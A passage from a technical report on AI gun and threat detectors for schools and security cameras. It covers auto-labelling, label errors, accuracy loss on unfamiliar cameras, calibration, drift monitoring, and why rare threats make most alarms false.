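Yang and colleagues tested a compromise on six specialised datasets. They took human labels for about 5% of the training images, fine-tuned SAM 3 on them, and had it label the rest. They then trained small detectors on both kinds of label. These are the scores for SAM 3 and YOLO11m, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95:

| Dataset | SAM 3 before fine-tuning | SAM 3 after | YOLO11m, 5% human labels only | YOLO11m, 5% human + SAM 3 labels | YOLO11m, 100% human labels |
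|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste sorting | 31.2 | 58.8 | 30.8 | 51.6 | 54.1 |
| VisDrone (aerial) | 26.1 | 27.1 | 12.5 | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Pigs | 2.4 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 72.6 |
| X-rays | 0.1 | 67.5 | 73.0 | 69.8 | 77.1 |
| Average of all six | 14.9 | 53.2 | 45.7 | 51.6 | 57.3 |

On average, SAM 3's labels closed about half of the gap in score between detectors trained with 5% and 100% human labels. They helped a lot with waste sorting but lowered the score on X-rays, where the small detector was better than SAM 3 after training on the human labels alone. A developer should therefore also train a detector on only the human labels to check whether the machine-made labels help.

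Fine-tuning the labelling model made the most difference. In the waste-sorting experiment, the smaller YOLO11n scored 32.7 when trained on labels from the original SAM 3 and 48.9 when trained on labels from the fine-tuned version.

Yang and colleagues also avoided having to choose between a high and a low threshold. When SAM 3's confidence was between 0.25 and 0.5, they kept the box but excluded it from the training error, so the small detector wasn't trained to treat it as either object or background. This added only about 0.2 points, and it can't help when SAM 3 proposes no box for an object.

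### Checking the labels

Reviewers who check only the labeller's boxes can find wrong classes, loose boxes and invented objects, but not pistols the labeller missed. They also need to check complete images, including some in which the labeller found nothing. For a gun detector, it would make sense to choose many of these from dark corridors and distant cameras.

Showing people a model's label can influence which label they choose. In Penquitt and colleagues' 2026 study, suggesting a class for kitchen objects in COCO raised the share of people who chose it by about 17 percentage points, but suggestions had no such effect for street scenes in KITTI.

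Quick checks can make labels worse. In the 2025 study of KITTI pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues asked 11 people a single question about each box, whether it showed a pedestrian. This introduced more errors than it removed. The team got better results by asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and by collecting more answers when people disagreed.

Another approach is to run two labellers and send a person the images on which they disagree. In COCO, for example, YOLO-World correctly labelled hair dryers that YOLOE missed. But Griffin and colleagues list the same three training datasets for both models, so the two may well make some of the same errors. Labellers trained on different data would probably provide a better check.

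Bhaskar (2025), in *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching*, instead used disagreement during training. Two YOLO models learned from the same machine-made labels, and each helped the other skip individual boxes that looked unreliable. Adding human labels for 10% of the data raised the mAP on KITTI further, to 58.0. Co-teaching can remove doubtful boxes, but if the labeller consistently makes the same mistake, both models may learn it.

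### Searching for label errors automatically

Automatic searches save people from reviewing every label, but they are much better at finding some types of error than others.

Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*, cut out the contents of each labelled box and compared them with the ten most similar cut-outs. If most of those had a different class, the software flagged the label. This method detected wrong classes well when errors were common, but it detected loose boxes poorly. It cannot find missed objects, because they have no box to cut out.

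On a cleaned version of VOC with few remaining errors, the software flagged between 1,794 and 4,671 boxes, depending on which model it used to compare the cut-outs. All five models together found only 63 real errors. Most of the other flagged boxes were correct labels for objects that were partly hidden or cut off.

On KITTI, the five models together found 1,195 wrong classes, while the best single model found 655. Only about 100 of the 1,195 lay outside the "don't care" regions, so the higher total is weaker evidence for using several models than it seems.

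In *The Label Imitation Game*, Griffin and Corso (2026) trained a second model to remove bad labels after auto-labelling. On VOC, averaged over three labellers and a range of thresholds, it raised the labels' precision from 56% to 63% and lowered their recall from 82% to 79%. The mAP of detectors trained on the labels rose from 65.6 to 67.5. On BDD, mAP barely changed (25.3 before and 25.2 after), but it reached 26.9 with a version of the second model fine-tuned on up to 100 human labels per class. Like the other filters, the model cannot add labels for missed objects.

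Finding missed objects requires another detector to propose boxes where there are no labels. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) compared three specialised search methods with a simple list of the detector's unmatched boxes, ordered by confidence. The simple list had the highest F1 score on all four datasets. On COCO, at its best setting, it found 51% of the label errors, and 38% of its suggestions were correct.

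These searches miss some errors too. In the KITTI pedestrian study, the search failed to find up to 66% of the missing or badly placed labels, mainly because its detectors never proposed a box for those people. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) describes a search model trained on simulated errors and warns that these do not cover every kind of real error.

### A test set labelled by people

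Griffin et al. and Yang et al. both tested their detectors against human labels, so their results show where auto-labelling fails. A developer of a threat classifier can do the same on a smaller scale by having people label the test images without seeing the machine's boxes.

One careful labeling pass may not be enough. Penquitt and colleagues' experts examined samples of the original human labels and found that 18.6% of visible objects were missing in VOC and 13.1% in COCO. For the new labels, several people marked objects in turn, each adding what earlier labelers had missed, and at least 11 people then judged the class of each object. This roughly halved the share of missing objects, to 9.3% in VOC and 6.1% in COCO.

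Developers can use staged recordings to check the labels without relying on anyone to spot the gun in the image. If the person carrying a replica follows a fixed route and notes the times, the developer knows which frames should contain it, even when the replica is too dark or distant for the labeller to find.

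## How far does accuracy fall in new conditions, and can the device notice?

In published tests, detectors moved to new conditions have lost between almost none and more than 90% of their accuracy. An edge device can detect some causes of this loss, such as heavy image noise or dense fog, but it cannot reliably detect when it is missing weapons.

Detector scores are again mAP or average precision out of 100, at an IoU threshold of 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

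### What can change

| Change | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Light and weather | Dusk, snow, a dirty lens | Less contrast, and parts of the object disappear |
| Camera height and lens | A ceiling camera replaces one at head height | The gun appears from above, and a wider lens makes it smaller |
| Video compression | The camera sends less data when the network is busy | Fine detail turns into blocks |
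| Distance | A drone at 400 metres instead of 100 | A quarter of the width in pixels |
| Background | Forest instead of desert | New shapes that resemble a threat |
| Kinds of threat | A weapon that was not in the training images | The detector may have no class for it |
| Mix of objects | A sports hall where people carry bats | More harmless lookalikes for each real threat |

These changes often happen together. A school that replaces a camera may get a new lens, viewing angle and compression method on the same day.

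Opponents also change how they and their equipment look once they know someone is using cameras to search for them, so test results can go out of date faster in military use than in a school corridor.

Hofmeijer and colleagues note that even foundation models, which are large models trained on huge general datasets, lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, especially in specialised fields such as military imagery. They also found little research on making detectors robust to new conditions. Most methods were developed for image classification and work poorly for detection, because a detector has to locate an object as well as name it. For example, some methods train a model to produce similar internal features for images from different places. In a detector, the background can dominate this process because the objects fill so little of the image.

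### Gun detectors on unfamiliar cameras

The clearest measurements for guns come from *CCTV-Gun*, which combined three collections of security camera images. Two show staged scenes, one from Monash University and one from the mock attack in Seville. The third has 1,616 frames from videos of 57 real robberies and 17 real shootings. The researchers trained five detectors on each collection and tested them on other images from it. They then trained the same five types on two collections and tested them on the third. These are the lowest and highest scores for handguns:

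| Test images | Trained on the same collection | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Monash (staged) | 87–92 | 48–61 |
| Seville (staged) | 37–49 | 16–27 |
| Real crimes | 43–57 | 4–12 |

The real crime videos are 320 by 240 pixels, and the average handgun in them is 16 pixels across, compared with 25 in the Monash images and 47 in the Seville images. Small size alone can't explain the low scores, because detectors trained on the same kind of footage scored several times higher.

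The two columns are not fully comparable. For the real crimes, the first column uses 185 test images and the second uses all 1,616. If frames from one robbery ended up in both the training and test sets, the figures in the first column are also too high. But the fall from around 50 to below 12 is too large for these problems to explain fully.

All the training images here came from security cameras. The researchers removed 4,954 stock photographs from the Monash collection because these did not show a security camera's view. A detector trained on such web images would probably do no better on the crime footage.

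People are easier to detect than handguns, so a system can seem to work better than it does. On the Seville images, the detectors trained elsewhere scored 83 to 88 for people, about as high as those trained on Seville images, but their scores for handguns were roughly half as high. Someone watching a live demonstration would see boxes around everyone in the corridor and might reasonably assume that the gun detection worked too.

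Ordinary test sets do not show how far accuracy falls in new conditions. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* reports a score of 94.3 for its weapon detector on 2,191 test images not used in training, almost the same as on the validation images. The test images came from the same dataset, so the score is little evidence of how well the detector would work in a new building, although the researchers take it as confirmation of good generalization.

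*A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (2026) found a similar pattern for models that describe vehicles. Moving them between fixed traffic cameras and more varied images affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. More training images did not prevent the fall, since models trained on the larger traffic-camera collection still did worse on the other images.

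### Drones, tanks and snow

The choice of training set also affects how well detectors find drones. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports tests of detectors on several collections of heat-camera images, using a lenient IoU threshold of 0.25. On three of the collections, YOLOv8l models scored between 68.5 and 74.7 when trained and tested on the same collection. Models trained on greyscale collections scored below 9.5 on another collection, LRDDv3.

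Even a detector trained on LRDDv3 scored only 41.8 on it, so new conditions were only part of the problem for other detectors tested there. The LRDDv3 detector transferred fairly well to other collections, much better than detectors trained on those collections did to LRDDv3. Between InfraTec and FLIR, accuracy hardly fell. Because the drop depends on the training images and the site, a buyer can't simply lower a supplier's score by a standard amount.

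Heat cameras often adjust their contrast automatically. The same study found that a sudden adjustment could make a detector lose a drone and fail to find it again, even though neither the drone nor the weather had changed.

The best-known military figures are for Maven, a US programme that uses vision models to find objects in images from drones, satellites and other sources. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow.

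These percentages resemble recall, so they do not show how many other objects Maven mistook for tanks. They also describe models from early 2024, which the military has probably replaced. Still, they show that an average can mislead about performance in a particular condition. If a unit looked for tanks equally often in snow and in clear weather, and Maven found 30% in snow and 70% in clear weather, its overall figure would be 50%, which would overstate how well it works for a commander in a snowy region.

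### COCO-O, then and now

*COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests how well general-purpose detectors cope with unusual images. Its 6,782 pictures, collected from the web, cover the same 80 classes as COCO's everyday photographs but look different. One group shows bad weather, and the others are sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos and handmade objects such as toys and origami.

A standard Faster R-CNN detector scored 37.4 on COCO and 16.4 on COCO-O, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Its score fell less in bad weather, to 25.1, and most on sketches, to 9.8. The weather result is the most relevant to security cameras, because a detector that fails on sketches or tattoos may still work well in a car park.

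Mao and colleagues tested more than 100 detectors to find out which parts of the design affect accuracy in new conditions. Faster R-CNN's COCO-O score rose to as much as 24.9 when they changed the backbone, the large part of the network that extracts features from the image. The score stayed between 15.1 and 18.6 when they changed the parts that combine these features and predict boxes.

Newer detectors vary widely. The table combines results from *Reparameterizing Your Object Detectors for Weight Space Programming* (Wang, 2026) and *RT-DETR-World* (2026). The sizes exclude the text-processing part that some models need during setup.

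| Detector | Weights (millions) | COCO | COCO-O | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World-S | 13 | 38.2 | 11.9 | 69% |
| YOLO26-N | 2.6 | 40.1 | 18.4 | 54% |
| YOLO26-S | 10.0 | 47.8 | 24.4 | 49% |
| ECDet-S | 9.9 | 51.7 | 30.1 | 42% |
| ECDet-L | 33.0 | 57.0 | 43.8 | 23% |
| RT-DETR-World-S | 36.5 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 19% |
| RT-DETR-World-B | 120.6 | 47.2 | 46.2 | 2% |

The smallest YOLO26 model, which fits easily on an edge device, lost about as large a share of its score as Faster R-CNN did in 2023. The largest RT-DETR-World model lost almost nothing. It uses a backbone called DINOv3, which its developers trained in advance on a very large collection of images. That collection probably includes plenty of drawings and cartoons, so the images in COCO-O may be fairly familiar to the model. Dim security footage with a 16-pixel handgun could be less familiar.

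More robust models also need more computing time. RT-DETR-World-B runs at 41 frames a second on an NVIDIA T4, a graphics card for data centres, and would be much slower on a small board. ECDet-S has about as many weights as YOLO26-S and lost less of its score, but it needs more than twice as many calculations per image.

### Weapons missing from the dataset

A detector can report only the classes its developers gave it. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (Mandal, Patra and Mahant, 2026) points out that public weapon datasets consist mostly of guns and knives in scenes from outside India, while attackers in India often use iron rods and wooden sticks. A detector trained only on guns and knives therefore has zero recall for rods, and testing it on images without rods would not reveal this.

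Mandal and colleagues filmed rods and sticks with a phone in 15 indoor and outdoor scenes, labelled 336 frames, and added them to 7,623 public images of guns and knives. They then trained a YOLOv8 model, which scored 91.9 for guns, 78.5 for knives and 75.4 for the new "blunt object" class on the validation images. Training for 100 passes through the data instead of 50 raised the blunt object score from 65.8 to 75.4.

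A few hundred images were therefore enough to make the detector respond to a new kind of weapon. Its accuracy on the street is much less clear. The validation set held about a fifth of the images, so it probably had only around 70 with rods or sticks. If frames from the same 15 scenes appeared in both training and validation, the score is too high. The team also ran the system on live video but did not measure its accuracy there.

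Adding a class for sticks and rods can cause false alarms, because people carry them for many ordinary reasons. Mandal and colleagues pass each detection to a vision-language model, which uses about five seconds of frames to classify the behaviour as suspicious or not. They did not measure how often this classification is correct. Before choosing a detector, a school in another country would have to check which objects used as weapons locally also have everyday uses.

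### Why confidence can stay high

A detector's confidence score often doesn't fall when the input is unfamiliar, because of how the detector calculates the score.

Suppose a very simple detector uses two features, how much an object looks like a dark tube and how clearly a hand is holding it. It combines them into a raw score:

z = 3 × (dark tube) + 2 × (in hand) − 4

It then converts z into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A typical pistol in the training images has a value of 1 for both features, so z is 1 and the confidence is 0.73. A folded black umbrella carried by a student looks even more like a dark tube, so its value for that feature is 1.5. The value for the hand feature is still 1, so z is 2.5 and the confidence is 0.92.

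The umbrella gets a higher score than the pistol even though the training images contained no umbrellas. Training adjusted the numbers 3, 2 and −4 to separate pistols from the harmless objects in the dataset. The calculation doesn't measure whether the object resembles anything from training. Real detectors use thousands of features, but their final step works in much the same way.

In thick fog, a detector may also find nothing, leaving no low confidence scores to signal a problem. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) stress in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* that an absence of detections does not mean the detector is working reliably. This matters a lot for a gun detector, which should normally report nothing, because its output is the same whether the corridor is safe or the camera is blinded.

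### Calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of detections with a score near 0.8 should be correct. Developers check this on a labelled test set by grouping detections by score and comparing each group's average score with the share that were correct.

If the confidence scores are too high, a common remedy is temperature scaling. The developer divides every raw score by a fixed number T before converting it to a confidence, and chooses T so that the confidences fit a labelled set. With T = 2, a raw score of 2.2 becomes 1.1, and the confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.75. This adds one division per score, which is negligible even on a Jetson Nano.

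Temperature scaling keeps detections of a class in the same order. If an umbrella mistaken for a pistol scored higher than a real pistol before scaling, it still does afterwards. The developer also has to lower the confidence threshold to match the scaled scores.

The main limitation is that T fits only the conditions of the labelled set. Suppose 800 of 1,000 detections scoring around 0.8 are correct in the test images, but only 500 of 1,000 on a new camera. The device still displays 0.8, and without labels from the new camera, nobody can tell that the score is too high. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new conditions, treats calibration as a separate property that developers need to preserve, along with the ability to propose boxes and tell classes apart.

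### Recognising unfamiliar or damaged images

Another approach is to examine the image itself instead of the detector's answers. The developer records the detector's internal features for thousands of training images and calculates their average and usual spread. The device then measures how far each new image's features are from that average. A large distance suggests the image is unlike the training data.

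An image can differ from the training data because its content is new or because its quality is poor. A clear image of a newly painted corridor may look unusual, while a blurred image of a familiar one may look normal. Becker and colleagues therefore built a monitor that responds to image quality and largely ignores content.

The monitor was trained on clear photographs damaged with random combinations of blur, noise, compression and other effects. Training pulled together the features of different photographs that had received the same combination and pushed apart the features of those that had received different ones. As a result, the features came to depend more on the damage than on what was in the picture. The monitor's score is the distance between an image's features and the average for clear images.

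The team tested this monitor and many alternatives on clear and artificially damaged COCO images. The table shows how well each one separated the two groups, measured as the percentage of the time it rated a randomly chosen damaged image as worse than a randomly chosen clear one. Random guessing would score 50.

| Monitor | Mildest damage | Strongest damage |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence scores | 53 | 78 |
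| Distance from average features (Mahalanobis) | 63 | 75 |
| Activation histograms | 64 | 86 |
| BRISQUE, a standard image-quality score | 75 | 83 |
| Classifier trained on clear and damaged images | 85 | 90 |
| Becker and colleagues' monitor | 89 | 97 |

Confidence scores were almost useless for mild damage. The confidence figures come from a different detector, RetinaNet, but the other detectors' confidence scores did no better. BRISQUE did surprisingly well without training on the detector's features, so a supplier could start with a method that simple.

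Real weather was harder for the monitor. When trained without weather effects, it scored 69 for heavy snow and 77 for dense fog in one set of driving images. Adding artificial snow, fog and similar effects to its training raised those scores to 72 and 82. For light snow in another set, the same change raised the score from 51, which is no better than chance, to 81.

The detailed results also show that the monitor was poor at detecting all but the most severe darkening of images, which matters for security cameras. It scored about 50 at the first four of five levels of darkening and 98 at the darkest. The milder levels may not have reduced the detector's accuracy much, since the monitor tended to give better warning of the kinds of damage that reduced accuracy most. But a school would need to test this in its own dim corridors.

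None of these scores shows whether the device has missed a gun. Becker and colleagues say their monitor measures how far image quality departs from normal and does not estimate whether individual detections are correct. A sharp, well-lit picture of an iron rod would pass the check even if the detector had never been trained to recognize rods.

### False warnings and computing cost

Even with a score of 97, the device needs a threshold for warning someone. Becker and colleagues report results for a threshold that lets through 95% of clear images. At that threshold, the monitor misses 26% of the mildly damaged images and 9% of the badly damaged ones. It also gives a false warning for the other 5% of clear images, which at 15 frames a second would be 45 false warnings a minute.

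The device can avoid this by checking one frame a minute and warning staff only if, say, half of the last 60 checks failed. Fog and a dirty lens last long enough for this rule to catch them. A sudden contrast change or a hand over the lens would need a faster rule. The supplier should also set the threshold using clear images from the site, because a camera whose picture always looks slightly unusual could otherwise trigger a permanent warning.

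Running the monitor on every frame increased the time for a YOLOv10-m model by 14%, from 4.87 to 5.54 milliseconds. The whole process, including image preparation, took about 4% longer. Becker and colleagues give no timings for an edge device. If the same 14% applied to the YOLO26s models described earlier, the monitor would add about 0.9 milliseconds on a Jetson Orin Nano Super and 15 milliseconds on the old Jetson Nano. The increase could be larger if the board's software runs the extra layers inefficiently. If the monitor ran only once a minute, even a slow one would hardly affect the detector.

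A warning is only useful if someone has decided how to respond to it. Becker and colleagues suggest that the system could take another image, process the image differently or switch to another model. A school might send a guard to a doorway whose camera has failed the check.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. It works with any detector, even a poor one.

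Suppose a school wants to find at least 90% of guns. The supplier collects 99 independent labelled examples of guns and records the detector's highest score for each. The tenth-lowest score is 0.42, so the supplier sets the threshold there. If a new gun's score is ranked with these 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest ten, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%.

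In general, the supplier multiplies the acceptable share of misses by one more than the number of examples, rounds down, and uses the score at that rank, counting from the lowest, as the threshold. The guarantee holds on average over the sets of examples the supplier could have collected, so any one set may give a threshold that is somewhat too high. The device only has to compare each score with the threshold. But a poor detector will need a very low threshold to find 90% of guns, and may then mistake many phones for guns.

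The guarantee also depends on new guns appearing in the same conditions as the 99 examples. If those examples were filmed in daylight and the attack happens at dusk, the new gun is more likely to rank near the bottom, and the chance of a miss can be far above 10%. The device gets no sign that the guarantee has failed. The examples must also be independent, so 99 frames from one staged walk do not count as 99 examples.

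Some versions of the method correct for changed conditions, but they need either a good estimate of how the conditions differ or a steady supply of correct labels for footage from the new site. Those labels will be hard to collect if real guns rarely appear on camera.

### Monitoring drift without labels

Conditions can also change gradually, as leaves grow in front of a camera or its lens gets dirty. Drift monitoring compares recent data with data from a period when the system was known to work. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), which deals with medical images, divides the methods into measures of distance between two sets of data, statistical tests, and classifiers trained to tell old data from new. If such a classifier can easily separate this month's images from last month's, the images have changed.

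A gun detector produces too few real detections to monitor directly. However, the device can record the brightness and sharpness of its images, the number of people it detects each hour, and the sizes and confidence scores of their bounding boxes. It can compare these records once a day with very little computing.

For example, suppose 20% of the boxes around people scored below 0.5 in the reference week, but 35% do this week. A common choice, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the score at which the share of boxes scoring lower differs most between the two weeks. If that score is 0.5, the gap is 15 percentage points. With 10,000 independent boxes in each week, a gap of only about 2 points would be statistically significant. The supplier therefore has to decide how large a gap matters in practice, or the test will raise an alarm whenever the weather changes. Video frames are also not independent,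 which makes small gaps even less meaningful.

A drop in the number of people detected could mean that the camera has moved or that the school holidays have started. Comparing the count with door records or a neighbouring camera can help tell these apart. But a steady count is only weak evidence that the device still detects weapons well. In the *CCTV-Gun* tests on the Seville images, scores for people stayed high while scores for handguns fell by roughly half.

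Some methods go further and adjust the model automatically. In Wang's experiments, correcting a detector's internal averages with unlabelled images raised its accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points in night and fog conditions. This is attractive for a remote camera, but the device is then no longer running the model the developer tested.

### After an update, which tests still count?

Suppliers retrain models, replace cameras and change thresholds, and each change can make old test results invalid. A new version with a better average score may still miss guns that the old one found. If the old model detected 90 of 100 test guns and the new one detects 92, the new one may have gained eight detections and lost six, and the six missed guns might all be in the same dark corridor.

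| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Recount hits, misses and false detections from stored scores |
| Retrained or adapted model | Run all the labelled tests and compare the two versions case by case |
| Camera, lens or compression setting | Record new images at the site and test on those |
| Different edge device or conversion software | Test the compiled model on the new device |

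Changing the threshold is the easiest case, provided the supplier has kept the test scores from before the threshold was applied. If the supplier kept only the detections that scored above 0.6, it can't work out how the device would perform with a threshold of 0.4.

A new model also needs a new calibration, and any conformal threshold has to be recalculated. Becker and colleagues say that a different camera may require a new warning threshold for their image-quality monitor, and a different detector design may require retraining the monitor.

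Buyers may not know that the system has changed, especially if a cloud supplier updates every customer at once. A contract could require notice of each new version, along with its test results and the threshold in use. The system should record the model version with every alert, so that an investigator can tell which one was running. To check how an update affects its own site, a school can repeat the same few staged walks with a replica gun after each update, including one in its darkest corridor.

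## Why can an accurate detector produce mostly false alarms?

Real threats are so rare that false alarms can outnumber correct alerts even when the detector seldom makes a mistake. A school's cameras record many millions of harmless images for every one that shows a gun, and each harmless image could trigger a false alarm.

Suppose a detector reports a gun in 99% of images that show one and in 1% of images that do not. On a test set of 500 images with guns and 500 without, it makes 495 correct detections and 5 false ones, so its precision is 99%. In a building where 10 images in a million show a gun, the same detector makes about 10 correct detections and 10,000 false ones per million images, so its precision is about 0.1%.

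Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let p be the share of images that show a gun, r the detector's recall, and f its false-positive rate, the share of gun-free images in which it reports a gun. Out of N images, the detector makes N × p × r correct detections and N × (1 − p) × f false ones. Dividing the correct detections by the total gives:

share of detections that are correct = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

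It is often easier to compare the two kinds of detection directly:

correct detections : false detections = [p / (1 − p)] × [r / f]

The first factor depends on the building and the second on the detector. Raising recall from 90% to 100% increases the ratio by only a ninth, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value increases the ratio tenfold.

### One mistake per million images

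For a sense of scale, Baltimore County's schools have 9,500 cameras, according to the Baltimore Banner, which cites Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The district's own figure is more than 7,000. The rest of this example is illustrative and does not describe how Omnilert's software performs.

If a detector examined one image a second from each of 9,500 cameras, it would process about 821 million images a day. With one false detection per million images, it would produce about 820 false detections a day.

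Now suppose that a real gun comes into view once a month, for 20 seconds, and that the detector has a recall of 90%. It would make 18 correct detections that month and about 24,600 false ones, so roughly one detection in 1,400 would be correct. For half of its detections to be correct, it would have to make no more than one false detection in about 1.4 billion images.

One image a second is a low rate. Omnilert says its software accepts 1 to 30 frames a second. At 15 frames a second, the same error rate would produce about 12,300 false detections a day, but not 15 times as many separate mistakes.

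### False alarms per camera per day

A detector that mistakes an umbrella for a rifle in one frame will probably do so again in the next, because neighbouring frames are alike. Someone who carries the umbrella through the view for 20 seconds could cause 20 false detections at one frame a second or 300 at 15 frames a second, but a guard would count either as one false alarm.

If the 821 daily detections came in groups of 20, there would be about 41 false alarms a day. But a single broom leaning against a wall could cause 86,400 false detections a day. The average error rate per image doesn't show whether a county has a few mistakes at every school or one badly placed broom.

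Suppliers need to merge repeated detections. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* describes a system that groups alarms by camera, type of event and subject, then suppresses repeats for a set time. But the system's weapon detector has only one class, "weapon", so a false alarm about a broom might suppress an alarm about a real weapon from the same camera until that time runs out.

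After merging, a buyer can count false alarms per camera per day. In the illustration, 41 false alarms a day across 9,500 cameras would be about one per camera every 230 days. Each of the roughly 165 schools would get one about every four days, and a principal can judge whether that is tolerable.

A high mAP does not show what share of alarms will be false in use, partly because that share depends on how often weapons appear in the images. The weapon detector in the same study, which had a high mAP, had a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 90.2%. Only 444 of its 2,191 test images contained no weapon, so about four in five showed one. The detector would have the same precision in a building only if weapons were as common there as in the test images.

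Those figures imply about 100 false detections, or one for every 22 test images. Most corridor images are easier, because they show an empty floor or people carrying nothing unusual, so the error rate on them should be much lower. But 444 weapon-free images are too few to tell whether it is one in ten thousand or one in ten million, and with 9,500 cameras, the higher rate would produce far more false alarms.

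A report of false alarms should also give the recall measured at the same settings, because a system that never sends an alert has no false alarms.

### Figures from real installations

The available field figures count different things at different stages. Evolv's entrance scanners use a different kind of sensor, but are useful here because their operators have published both the number of scans and the number of weapons found.

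| System | Alerts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert, Baltimore County, November 2023 to November 2025 | Thousands, after Omnilert's staff had reviewed them | Fewer than 1% required police |
| ZeroEyes, clients across the US, 2026 | About 4,000 | Over 160 police apprehensions |
| Evolv, six Baltimore City schools, 2023 | Over 17,500 from about 73,000 scans | 10 weapons |
| Evolv, 27 Baltimore City high schools | About 30% of 14,000 entries each morning | No weapons in one school year, one BB gun in part of the next |
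| Evolv, New York subway trial | 130 from about 3,000 searches | 12 knives, no guns |

The Baltimore County alerts are the 4% of flagged objects that Omnilert's staff forwarded. Nobody has published the exact number of alerts, but if "thousands" means 5,000, the software flagged about 125,000 objects in two years, or roughly one per camera every eight weeks.

These figures show how much work the system creates for reviewers and school staff, but not its false-alarm rate. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that 99% of alerts were false positives, and the students suing the district make a similar claim. But some of those alerts were for replica weapons, as Matthews notes. The share of alerts that showed real guns could also be well below 1%, because police may have been needed for something that turned out to be harmless.

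ZeroEyes' figures come from one of its executives, who spoke to KTNV, a Las Vegas television station. About 4% of its alerts led to an apprehension, which the company says does not necessarily mean an arrest. Police may apprehend someone who turns out to be carrying a toy, and an alert about a real gun may lead to no apprehension if the person is an off-duty officer or leaves before the police arrive. The share of alerts that involved real guns could therefore be higher or lower than 4%.

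Some of the 4,000 alerts may not have been warnings of an attack. A security team member at Cornerstone Christian Academy in Las Vegas told KTNV that the school had not had any real activations, but that ZeroEyes also notifies it of things that are only somewhat suspicious.

Two reports describe another of ZeroEyes' figures differently. The company told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". In The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), a spokesperson said it had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. If both refer to the same count, an unknown share of those weapons were fake.

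### What the entrance scanners add

Evolv's 2023 trial illustrates Bayes' rule. About 24% of scans triggered an alert, based on the counts in WCBM's *Baltimore City Council to hold hearing on AI weapon detection in schools*. Baltimore Fishbowl's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools* reports that staff found weapons in 10 cases, which a district spokesman described as 1% of alerts. But 10 out of 17,500 alerts is about 0.06%, or one in 1,750.

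Reducing the false-positive rate from 24% to 1% would still have left about 730 false alarms for 10 weapons.

In the New York subway, 12 of 130 alerts were correct, or about 9%, according to figures published by ArcaMax. The ratio of correct to false alerts was about 180 times as high as in the Baltimore trial. Only a small part of this difference came from the scanners' false-positive rate, which was between five and six times lower in New York. The rest arose because staff found weapons about 30 times as often per person scanned. A buyer who saw only the share of correct alerts might conclude that New York had a vastly better scanner, although the difference came mainly from more knives among the people scanned.

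ArcaMax also gives a "failure rate" of 4.29% for the subway trial. This matches 118 false alarms in about 2,750 searches, so it probably measures false alarms, not missed weapons. Not everyone who passed without an alert was searched, so the number of missed weapons is unknown.

The later Baltimore figures have the same limitation. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that school officials told a council committee that about 30% of entries triggered alerts, or about 4,200 every morning, nearly all of them for items such as laptops and drink containers. WCBM's *Baltimore City Schools says AI weapons detection technology only used at school* attributes these numbers to a pilot, but they cover 27 high schools, which fits current use better than the six-school trial.

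The district's chief of staff said the scanners seemed to be a deterrent, since they were finding few weapons. Deterrence may explain this result, but the count would also be low if few students had brought weapons before or if the scanners were missing weapons.

### Raising the confidence threshold

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the confidence threshold. In the invented example near the start of the report, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 cut false detections from 30 to 8, but also cut recall from 90% to 72%. The same change in the 9,500-camera illustration would reduce false detections from 821 to about 220 a day. The share of detections that were correct would rise only from 0.07% to 0.22%, and the detector would miss 28 guns in 100 instead of 10.

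An object with a high score can still be unlikely to be a gun. According to the students' lawsuit, Omnilert's software gave a 90% probability of a firearm in the alert that preceded the handcuffing at Kenwood High School. Suppose a developer has calibrated a detector on test images in which half of the objects are guns and half are harmless lookalikes. Among objects that score 0.9, there are then nine guns for every lookalike. If only one in 10,000 such objects at a school is a gun, there are only about nine guns for every 10,000 lookalikes at that score, and the probability of a gun falls from 90% to about 0.09%.

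The right threshold depends on the costs of the two mistakes. If q is the real probability of a threat, sending an alert reduces the expected harm when:

q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a threat is 10,000 times as bad as making a reviewer look at a harmless image, the system should flag any image with more than about a 0.01% chance of showing a threat. If missing a threat is only 100 times as bad as sending armed police to a school by mistake, the threshold for calling them should be about 1%. These ratios are invented, and people will disagree about them, but they show why one system may need several thresholds.

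The same choice arises with entrance scanners. After the Baltimore City trial, in which Chromebooks repeatedly triggered alerts, the district's chief operating officer told WMAR that staff had learned to pay attention to sensitivity levels. A less sensitive setting should reduce alerts from laptops, but it may also let smaller weapons through.

### Training on harmless lookalikes

A hard negative is a harmless object that looks like a threat, such as a phone held like a pistol. Training on hard negatives helps the detector distinguish them from real threats, which can reduce false alarms without raising the threshold.

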